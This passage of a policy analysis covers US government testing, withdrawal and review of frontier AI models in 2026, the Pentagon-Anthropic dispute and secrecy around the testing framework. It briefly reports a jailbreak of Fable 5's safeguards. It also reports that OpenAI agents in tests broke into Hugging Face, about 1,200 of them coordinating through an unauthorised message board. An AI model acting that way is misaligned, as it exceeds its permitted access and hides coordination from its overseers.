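Officials had some good reasons to take Amazon's report seriously. Amazon knew Anthropic's models well and had a financial interest in the company's success. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so anyone who fully bypassed them would have had what Anthropic called the most effective model for finding and exploiting software flaws. Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. If he was right, the risk grew with every hour the model stayed online, and a company can switch a hosted model back on if the alarm proves false.

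The public evidence points to a smaller problem. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models that could do the same work, and anyone with Amazon's report could check the claim. Kimi K2.7 matters most because if a Chinese model could find the same flaws, keeping Fable 5 away from Chinese military intelligence achieved very little. On Rasser's scale, this looks like a narrow jailbreak, which calls for a patch.

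A ban by nationality was poorly suited to the danger. It left an American criminal legally free to use the model but barred foreign researchers at Anthropic, whom Rozenshtein thought the company might need for the repair. The ban affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

The government's best argument is that it tried a milder approach first. According to the Atlantic Council article, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before it turned to export controls. Anthropic's two public accounts do not mention a request to fix or pull the model. If Anthropic did refuse, some pressure was reasonable, but a written demand with a deadline of a few days would have been a more proportionate next step. The new classifier took about two weeks, so the company could evidently produce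 a fix without an order that affected all its customers.

The case for limiting GPT-5.6 is stronger. Nobody lost a service they were already using, CAISI used the time to run tests, and the restriction ended in under two weeks. But officials have never said what they were looking for, which weakens the case.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest case that the government is in effect licensing models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one, because the administration sets the standard, decides who gets early access and influences when the public can have a model. In October, his *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the government's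 framework covered. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also described an involuntary approval system in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The free-market ICLE had warned on the day of the June order, in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies.

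After the report that GPT-5.6 had been approved for release, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

A licence normally involves a legal duty to apply, a known standard, an official who can refuse and a penalty for going ahead anyway. OpenAI had no duty to apply, and there was no published standard. But officials approved its first customers one by one, and the Commerce Department had just shut down its main competitor's best models. No sensible company would have treated a request in those circumstances as optional, so the charge that this amounted to licensing is largely right about June and July. Two cases in one summer do not show that every later release has needed approval, though, and this is hard to check because the August framework is secret.

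An informal system can be worse for a developer than formal licensing. A company that meets the conditions of an ordinary licence can insist on getting it and appeal if an official refuses, but OpenAI had nothing to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who called the arrangement the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. Some in the industry missed Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

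The two companies objected to different things. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law by Congress and based on technical facts. OpenAI wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. Altman had softened two weeks later, saying that testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick". By then OpenAI had released its model, and he had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the people who would review the next one.

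Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president might need a temporary power to restrict a model. He worries most that an administration could abuse secret rules, for example by giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other's. The administration's separate dispute with Anthropic over military use makes suspicion of such abuse harder to dismiss.

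Several writers have proposed a narrower power. The Atlantic Council article proposes letting the Commerce Department restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. Congressional committees would see the evidence within 48 hours, and an order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence supported it. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the 19-day shutdown, but requiring a written finding could have changed its course, since CAISI apparently thought well of the safeguards. However, the article warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if disclosures lead to enforcement.

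Rasser's version allows 72 hours for an emergency review. He thinks this is feasible because testers would only have to check one reported exploit against results they already had. Under that limit, testers in June would have had to decide by about the Monday after the government received Amazon's report.

### What a delay costs

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) over a delay of *d* days, or by about 21% during a 30-day review.

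| Delay | Days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, from limited to general release | 13 | 9% |
| Fable 5, from withdrawal to return | 19 | 13% |
| Full government review under the June order | 30 | 21% |
| The same review, then a partner phase as long as GPT-5.6's | 43 | 31% |
| Review period in an earlier draft of the order | 90 | 76% |

*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the public usually gets a model only after a partner phase, which is why the 43-day row matters. Fenwick also confirms that officials cut the review from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the order. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed the shorter version 12 days later. The shorter review mattered a lot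 to developers because models can improve by three-quarters on this measure in 90 days.

These percentages do not measure how much progress is lost to a delay. Suppose that Kestrel, the imaginary hacking model, can complete 10-hour tasks when its developer finishes it. If the government takes 30 days to review it, the best models in the laboratories may complete 12-hour tasks by the time customers get Kestrel. Customers are then using an older model than they might have had, but the developer's own engineers have been using Kestrel all month, and the team building its successor has kept working.

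If every model waits 30 days for review, the models available to the public stay 30 days behind those in the laboratories and improve at the same rate. The lag would grow only if developers stopped work on the next model during each review. Reviews can also overlap with the weeks that companies already spend attacking their own safeguards, so a 30-day review may postpone a launch by much less than 30 days.

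Delaying a release does slow development somewhat, because the developer loses revenue it could have spent on computing power, learns less from customers, and has to send some of its experts to help officials. The June order against Anthropic was unusually damaging because it also shut out the company's foreign researchers, who could have kept working during a normal release delay.

For the same reason, delaying release does little to prevent harm inside a laboratory. Less than two weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that had broken into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A later public release would not have prevented the break-in, because the model was already running at OpenAI.

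Customers outside the trusted group bear much of the harm, and a sudden withdrawal hurts them more than a planned delay. A business can plan around a launch date, but Fable 5's customers lost a service they were already using. Legion told the court that the loss was eroding its viability. Cyber defenders also lost tools. CEPA, a think tank that studies US-European relations, argues that the shutdown hurt them while Chinese competitors gained ground. The companies approved for early access had an advantage over their rivals while the restrictions lasted.

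Competitiveness is a strong objection to shutdowns and a weaker one to short reviews. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A 30-day wait barely slows the laboratories and is short compared with an American lead of several months. But a foreign hospital or bank that saw Washington cut off every foreign user on a Friday evening has reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve, even a weaker one. Rasser gives no figures for customers lost this way, but he offers a reason to think a regular review could win some back. Federal agencies adopted cloud computing faster once they could rely on a shared security approval, and foreign buyers might value an American security review in the same way.

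## Separating the government's roles as tester and customer

The government that held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 also buys AI models for its armed forces, intelligence agencies and offices. Officials who have spent a month attacking a model know what it does well and how to get past its refusals, and military planners can use that knowledge as well as safety officials. An agency may excuse the faults of a model it wants to use, and it has a reason to judge a model dangerous if it is in a dispute with the supplier.

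The company is in an awkward position too. Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary hacking model, is bidding for a Pentagon contract while government testers examine the model. If the testers talk to the buyers, the developer could lose the sale over any fault it admits, and the testers could report any limit it places on military use as a security finding.

### Two presidential documents in one week

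President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026, three days after his testing order. It told the defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", and gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several companies.

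The memorandum requires these models to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means the ability to monitor and correct what a system does, which the public would also want. But the memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a model that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, relayed by Fudan University, links this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

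A safeguard can therefore look like a strength to an official testing a model and a defect to an official using it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to get the agency a suitable set-up. A tester acting for the public might have counted those refusals in the model's favor.

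NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red-team exercises, shared intelligence about threats and help with vetting staff. The stated aim is to protect American models from theft and distillation, so the exercises could strengthen a company's security without establishing whether its model is safe to release.

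| | Executive Order 14409, 2 June | NSPM-11, 5 June |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Assess models' hacking ability and strengthen cyber-defence | Get the best models to soldiers and spies |
| Timing | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners | "Without delay" |
| The NSA's part | Decides which models count as covered | Helps write the agencies' test methods and works with companies on security |
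| Pressure on companies | Participation is voluntary | Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly depart from the policy |
| Role for Commerce | Consulted, through NIST, on the design | None named |
| Limits on using a model received for testing | "Use" requirements, left to the framework | None |

The NSA is both a tester and a customer, because it is one of the agencies meant to be supplied under NSPM-11. NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which had given CAISI the lead in unclassified testing, but CAISI kept its agreements with developers.

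Agencies that end a contract under NSPM-11 can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". This is useful because a government has at least as much reason to test a model from a company it distrusts as one from a company it trusts. It would be more useful if testing did not depend on a temporary waiver. The clause probably does not cover CAISI's voluntary agreements, because it concerns contracts for national security systems.

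### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms had always ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other limits but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

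Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in combat without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. A neutral tester could have helped assess the first argument, since reliability can be measured, but no test could settle whether a company should be able to forbid a lawful use.

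On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might be sabotaged. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the second implied that the Pentagon needed a product that the first treated as too dangerous to use.

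Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to do so, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, and that same day the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

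Michael had also written the risk assessment behind the designation. Pentagon rules give that job to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said reorganisations had moved the work to his office. The buyer in a contract dispute had therefore judged whether the seller was a security threat. Michael's four-page memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons.

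Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's measures on 26 March while she considered the case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

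Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic was not one. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, thought Lin had given too little weight to the Pentagon's needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the military faces uncertainty in its operations if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker one for Hegseth's order, which forbade military contractors from using Claude even for their own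 accounting.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working. The majority held that the law does not require bad motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

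Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her warning also matters for testing, because a developer that tells officials its model is unfit for some military task may now wonder whether they will treat this as a safety finding or as disloyalty.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

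The judges also differed on how much testing could protect the Pentagon. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and that the government had not explained in the record why those tests would miss a hidden change. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. The concern that tests could miss a change has some technical basis, since a rare fault may not appear even in many test runs. But this applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" system.

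### Testing and use during the dispute

Trump's February order made no exception for testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for nuclear questions, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Lin's March injunction restored the status quo from before the order. By April, CAISI was testing Mythos Preview's hacking ability, according to a Politico report relayed in Invezz's *US agencies quietly test Anthropic's new model despite Trump ban* (2026).

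Axios reported on 19 April that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was already using the model, and one of its sources said that use was spreading within the department. A month later, government lawyers defended the designation in court while officials worked out how to adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Michael tried to reconcile the two positions by saying that Anthropic would not be a vendor but that using Mythos to find and patch flaws was "sort of a different category" (MeriTalk, *Pentagon CTO Says Anthropic Won't Be DOD Vendor*). He had earlier said that the NSA and the Commerce Department were evaluating all frontier models, including Chinese ones (Jain, 2026, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*). His distinction makes sense for testing, since CAISI can examine a model that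 nobody in the government intends to buy. It works less well for the NSA, which would depend on Mythos in much the same way whether or not Anthropic counted as a vendor.

The NSA's use of the model also expanded. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* cites a Financial Times report that the agency first used the model on its own systems, then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, and later explored offensive operations. Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It is unclear whether the NSA has used Mythos in a live attack.

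The New York Times reported that Anthropic and the government were finalising a contract for the NSA. According to the report, as summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the contract bars the model from processing Americans' data and omits the "any lawful use" wording. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly approved it because Mythos could run on the older chips in the NSA's classified networks. If the report is right, the government was ready to accept a limit similar to one the Pentagon had treated as a threat to national security.

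Testing and use both continued, but access to the model did not depend only on need. Axios reported that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, did not have Mythos Preview in April. CISA got it in about the second week of June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5, DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The June export-control directive also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes.

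### How test results reach buyers

The Pentagon runs its own tests before it uses a model. For each new Claude model, its testers write prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare the answers with those of people and with reference scores from other models. Anthropic answers questions but does not supervise the testing. These tests show what a buyer needs to know, which is whether a model suits a particular job, but they would not show whether the model is safe for the public to use.

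NSPM-11 gave the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit common test methods for the agencies. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). A company that failed such a test could then lose sales across the defence and intelligence agencies, so companies would have a strong incentive to prepare their models for what the NSA measures.

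Neither of the June documents gives CAISI a role in purchasing or explains what a buyer should do with a CAISI finding. This helps keep the roles of tester and customer apart, since a developer can show CAISI a flaw without automatically harming its bid. But if CAISI found that a model was easy to hijack, a purchasing officer elsewhere in the government might never hear about it.

Britain separates the roles more clearly on paper. The AI Security Institute tests models and does not buy them for other departments, and the government's memoranda with developers state that signing will not affect procurement. But those disclaimers do not cover how a model that the institute has received for testing may be used. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through the institute. They may only be helping with the tests, which need their expertise. But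 a testing body that passes a model to an intelligence agency also becomes a supplier, unless the agency has agreed to use the model only for testing.

### Ways to keep the roles apart

The simplest way to separate the roles is to have one agency test models and another buy them. The testers then have no operation that needs the model and no budget that depends on the result. The drawback is that the best hacking and weapons experts work for agencies that also want to use the models. Those agencies could lend staff to CAISI, as they already do through the TRAINS Taskforce, on condition that the staff do not work on purchasing or operations involving the same model for a fixed period.

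Different agencies still answer to the same president. Agencies that were not involved in the Pentagon's dispute stopped using Claude within hours of Trump's post, and stop-work orders also went to a body that had been helping to make the model safer. A statute could protect CAISI's testing from such orders by requiring the testing to continue whatever happens to a company's contracts.

A written limit on the use of test access would deal more directly with the NSA's multiple roles. The testing order already provides for "use" requirements, which could restrict the agency to evaluation, name the people allowed to log in and require it to delete its copy of the model afterwards. They could also require testers to report any software flaw they find to the software's maker unless a separate panel agrees to keep it secret. These limits would cost little and would not delay a test, but they would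 be hard to enforce on classified networks. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude there, and other developers probably could not see prompts to their models either. An inspector general with the right clearance would have to check the logs.

Published purchasing rules would protect companies from a different abuse, in which officials use the threat of a bad security finding to win a commercial argument. Anthropic knew what the Pentagon wanted, because Hegseth announced in January that AI contracts must allow "any lawful use", but it could not have learned from any rule that refusing would lead to a ban on dealings with every military contractor. Under a better rule, the ordinary consequence of rejecting a contract term would be losing the contract. NSPM-11 is vague on this point, since it tells agencies to end contracts over a "pattern of conduct" without defining one.

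The main objection to all these proposals is that defenders cannot wait. If Kestrel can find flaws in a water company's software, criminals may soon have a model that can too, and each week officials spend on testing delays repairs. Michael argued that the government had to use Mythos to "harden up systems", and the testing order tells CISA to help agencies, hospitals and local utilities get covered models for their defence.

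This is a strong argument for early use, but it does not require the testers to be the users. A developer could deliver one copy to CAISI for evaluation and another to CISA for use in repairs on the same day, under separate terms. Anthropic did something similar in April, when Project Glasswing gave defenders Mythos Preview while CAISI was testing it. CISA's wait of about two months suggests that including the NSA in the government's testing arrangements does little to get a model to civilian defenders.

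The argument also supports defensive use of the models better than offensive use. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations* gives the rationale that America's adversaries will use such models too. They probably will, but an agency planning an attack wants to keep open the same software flaws that defenders want to fix. An agency given a model to protect hospitals should need new permission before using it to break into foreign networks.

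### Evidence of misuse

Several kinds of evidence would show that an agency had used test access for something other than testing. The developer's logs might contain requests aimed at real foreign networks, or accounts belonging to people outside the test team. A copy of the model that was due for deletion might turn up on an operational system. A flaw that testers found in May might be used in an intelligence operation in July, without anyone having warned the company that could have fixed it.

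No evidence of this kind appears to be public. The NSA reportedly got Mythos through Project Glasswing and not through a testing agreement, so its offensive work with the model does not seem to be an example. The British agencies did get access through a tester, but nobody has said publicly what they are allowed to do with it. Secrecy would hide most misuse, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring.

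There is better evidence that a purchasing dispute can affect a security judgement. Lin reviewed the government's own record, including a risk assessment by the official who was negotiating the contract, and concluded that the government's stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the Pentagon had "ample support" under the broader law, so the courts have not settled whether Anthropic posed a risk. The case for separating the roles holds either way, because even a sound assessment is hard to trust when its author is bargaining with the company.

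The NSA's position has since grown stronger. In late August its deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies had joined the voluntary scheme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The "use" requirements that should limit what the NSA does with those models are in the framework that the White House has kept secret. Officials could publish those requirements without revealing anything about the benchmark, and developers would then know whether the NSA may keep using a model after the 30 days.

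## Deciding who may see the tests and their results

Few people have read the rules on what the NSA may do with a developer's model. The White House previewed its testing framework to a select group of technology companies in August, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Companies outside that group, and hospitals that might want early access to a model, have had to infer its contents from the June order and what developers do.

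A government can decide separately whether to publish its test questions, its testing rules and its results, though arguments about secrecy often treat the three as one. The questions are the test material, such as a simulated network or a set of prompts about pathogens. The rules determine which models the government tests, for how long, and who gets a model early. The results are what the testers found. The UK AI Security Institute withholds its most dangerous questions and publishes many of its results. The White House has kept all three secret for covered frontier models.

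### What each audience needs

| Audience | Safety assurance | National security | Capability promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full findings, quickly | Findings, without the secret questions | Findings in private, before customers hear of them |
| Public | Rules and results, at least after repairs | Warnings, with nothing an attacker could use | Good results, and rules that let companies plan |
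| Legislators | Enough to judge whether the testing works | Classified briefings for a few members | Evidence that heavier laws are unnecessary |
| Allied governments | Early access, as a second check | Access for close allies, after securing one's own systems | Reassurance for foreign buyers, without helping foreign rivals |

Officials with any of these aims want the developer to hear about faults quickly, because only the developer can fix them. They have to be more careful about sharing the test questions, because an engineer who sees the exact prompts that a model failed can repair it faster but could also train the next version to pass those prompts and little else. The National Nuclear Security Administration avoided this problem with Anthropic by sharing a list of warning signs and keeping the underlying weapons secrets to itself.

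The public mostly needs results it can act on. The British institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its Zero Energy network on every attempt, and a company's security manager could use that finding to argue for a bigger budget without knowing how the model did it. A minister promoting the industry might have welcomed the result as proof of a powerful product, but would have been less keen to publicise GPT-6 Astra's attacks on forbidden targets.

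Legislators can hear secrets in closed briefings, but they can't then ask an outside expert whether the test was any good, or use what they heard in open debate. The British institute does some of its reporting to politicians in public. Its two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which went online the next day.

### How American testing became secret

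American and British testers published joint reports on two American models in late 2024. The web page about CAISI's May 2026 agreements with developers later went missing, and in June officials reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing reports on models' capabilities. The missing page proves little, since agencies move and delete pages for routine reasons. The reported order can't have covered every model, because CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July and September. In practice, CAISI has stopped publishing reports on models from American companies, whose products the government wants to promote.

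The framework dates from 31 July, a day before the deadline set by the June order. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Classification was apparently not the reason, since Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites an official who argued that the White House need not "broadcast" a document merely because it is unclassified.

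### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, asked four federal agencies for the framework and requested a fast reply. It used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, answered that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a sworn declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The organisation sued on 1 September.

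The first records arrived within about two weeks. The White House's science office sent 132 pages but had blacked out nearly all of them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two of the office's senior officials had taken part in the discussion.

On 15 September the two sides narrowed Protect Democracy's request to the text of the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE is a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to collect reports of software flaws and decide which to fix first.

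The government refused on 30 October. The Information reported that it did so despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy in September. Its letter came with a list that describes each withheld record without revealing it, which lawyers call a *Vaughn index*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out the contents:

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds claimed |
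|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information; privileged discussions |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged discussions |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

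The government said it could not release even part of any of the 60 pages.

Some of these grounds look weaker than others. The national security exemption protects only information that officials have properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, as American rules sometimes allow, or the official may have been wrong. The privilege for internal discussion mainly protects advice given before a decision, so it fits a draft order better than a finished framework that officials have already shown to companies. But the government also claims a separate privilege for presidential communications. Congress passed the 2015 law to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats, and it is not obvious why the law would cover rules that officials wrote themselves.

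The index also supports the critics who say that approval became routine. The emails about partners began on 25 June, more than a month before the framework existed, and continued for nearly seven weeks after it was finished. Officials were therefore still clearing partners long after the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had ended. The index does not identify the models, so it can't show that every release needed this clearance.

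The government says it is withholding the names because it took them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This suggests that developers proposed their own customers as partners. If so, a rural hospital that had never bought from Anthropic or OpenAI may have had little chance of being chosen, even though the June order gives rural hospitals as an example of who might need help.

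The government pointed to only one record on legal authority, the draft of the executive order. It may have other legal advice that fell outside the search, but a draft of the order does little to show legal authority for a scheme that the order itself created. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November. A judge could read the 60 pages in private and order the government to release some of them.

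### Good reasons for secrecy

Benchmarks leak, and a model trained on the questions may score well by remembering the answers. Testers would then have to write new questions, and good ones take months to build. This is a strong reason to hide the questions, but it does not apply to a seven-page framework, since memorising the government's procedures would not make a model better at hacking.

If the threshold were published, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid a review. Hiding it prevents little evasion under the June order, because developers can already decline a review, but it would matter a great deal if reviews were compulsory. Secrecy also keeps hostile governments from learning exactly which abilities worry American officials.

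Results can help attackers too. A report that a particular trick defeats a model's safeguards gives attackers most of what they need to use it until the developer fixes the fault. A capability score is less dangerous, though a foreign intelligence service might use it to choose which model to steal. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, has said AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. But developers advertise their best models' abilities, so a government score would add little to what a spy could already read.

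The government defends keeping partners' names secret on commercial grounds, and companies do guard their customer lists from rivals. Security is a more important reason. A thief needs only one employee's password to use a powerful hacking model, so a list of the organisations with early access could help thieves choose targets. That risk falls once the model goes on general sale, and the case for secrecy then weakens too.

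Developers may also tell CAISI more if they know that the conversation will stay private.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't correct a mistake in a test they know nothing about. They can contribute when they have the evidence, as they did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 26 August, five weeks after disclosing the incident, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. According to Protect Democracy, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

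Researchers trying to prevent a repeat could learn from both documents, but they could not find out whether the government's new tests check for this kind of behaviour, or whether its requirements conflict with the fixes they were designing. OpenAI allowed far more scrutiny than the government has allowed for its own framework, though it was not full public scrutiny, because OpenAI chose which outsiders to invite and had its reputation to protect.

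Secrecy also leaves Congress making decisions with little information. GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A senior official said that without an extension the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress therefore had to decide whether to extend the protections without having seen the programme's terms.

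Favouritism is the most serious worry. Early access is commercially valuable, and a company that doesn't get it cannot find out why. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has used its regulatory powers to play companies off against each other and has retaliated against AI firms. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic gives some support to the claim of retaliation. Nobody has shown that officials chose a trusted partner as a favour, but because the names and criteria are both secret, officials who chose fairly could not prove that they had.

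The objections come from the right as well as the left. Twenty-eight organisations, including the liberal Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) in September. They warned that a framework shown only to the largest AI companies could help those companies entrench themselves at the expense of smaller and open-source developers. A small developer can't prepare for a review whose requirements only its larger competitors have seen.

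Delay makes the problem worse. The refusal came 12 weeks after the request. In that time, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Even if Protect Democracy wins, it may get the rules officials used to review models that have since been replaced.

### Publishing some of it

The dispute is mostly about a seven-page document and how officials choose partners, so the two sides are closer than the lawsuit makes them look. Protect Democracy is not asking for the classified benchmark or the threshold. The coalition asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and accepts that officials may need to withhold some portions.

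Publishing only the rules would do very little harm to security. Developers would know how long a review takes and what the government may do with their models, and excluded companies would know how to apply. Every quarter, officials could also publish how many models they had reviewed, how long they had kept each one, and how many partners they had approved in each industry. Readers could then see whether hospitals were getting any models, without learning which hospitals.

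A government could go further and publish its methods and thresholds but not its results. For instance, it might say that it considers a model dangerous if it can take over a defended company network in at least half of its attempts. Outside experts could then debate whether that threshold is too high, while the test network stayed secret. This would suit developers, who could plan around the threshold without having bad scores made public. It would help customers much less, because they would know how the government judges models but not how the model on sale had scored.

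CAISI already does the opposite with Chinese models, publishing results while hiding some of the questions. Readers learn how a model did but have to trust that the hidden tests were fair. For example, nobody outside CAISI can check its claim that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

Officials could easily make such claims checkable. Before testing, they would run the file of questions through a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can work back from the string to the questions, and changing a single word would produce a different string. Officials would publish the string immediately and the questions a year or two later, after retiring the test. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and confirm that the questions had not changed. This would rule out choosing the questions afterwards to suit the answer, but it would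 not show that the questions were good or that the testers had reported the scores honestly.

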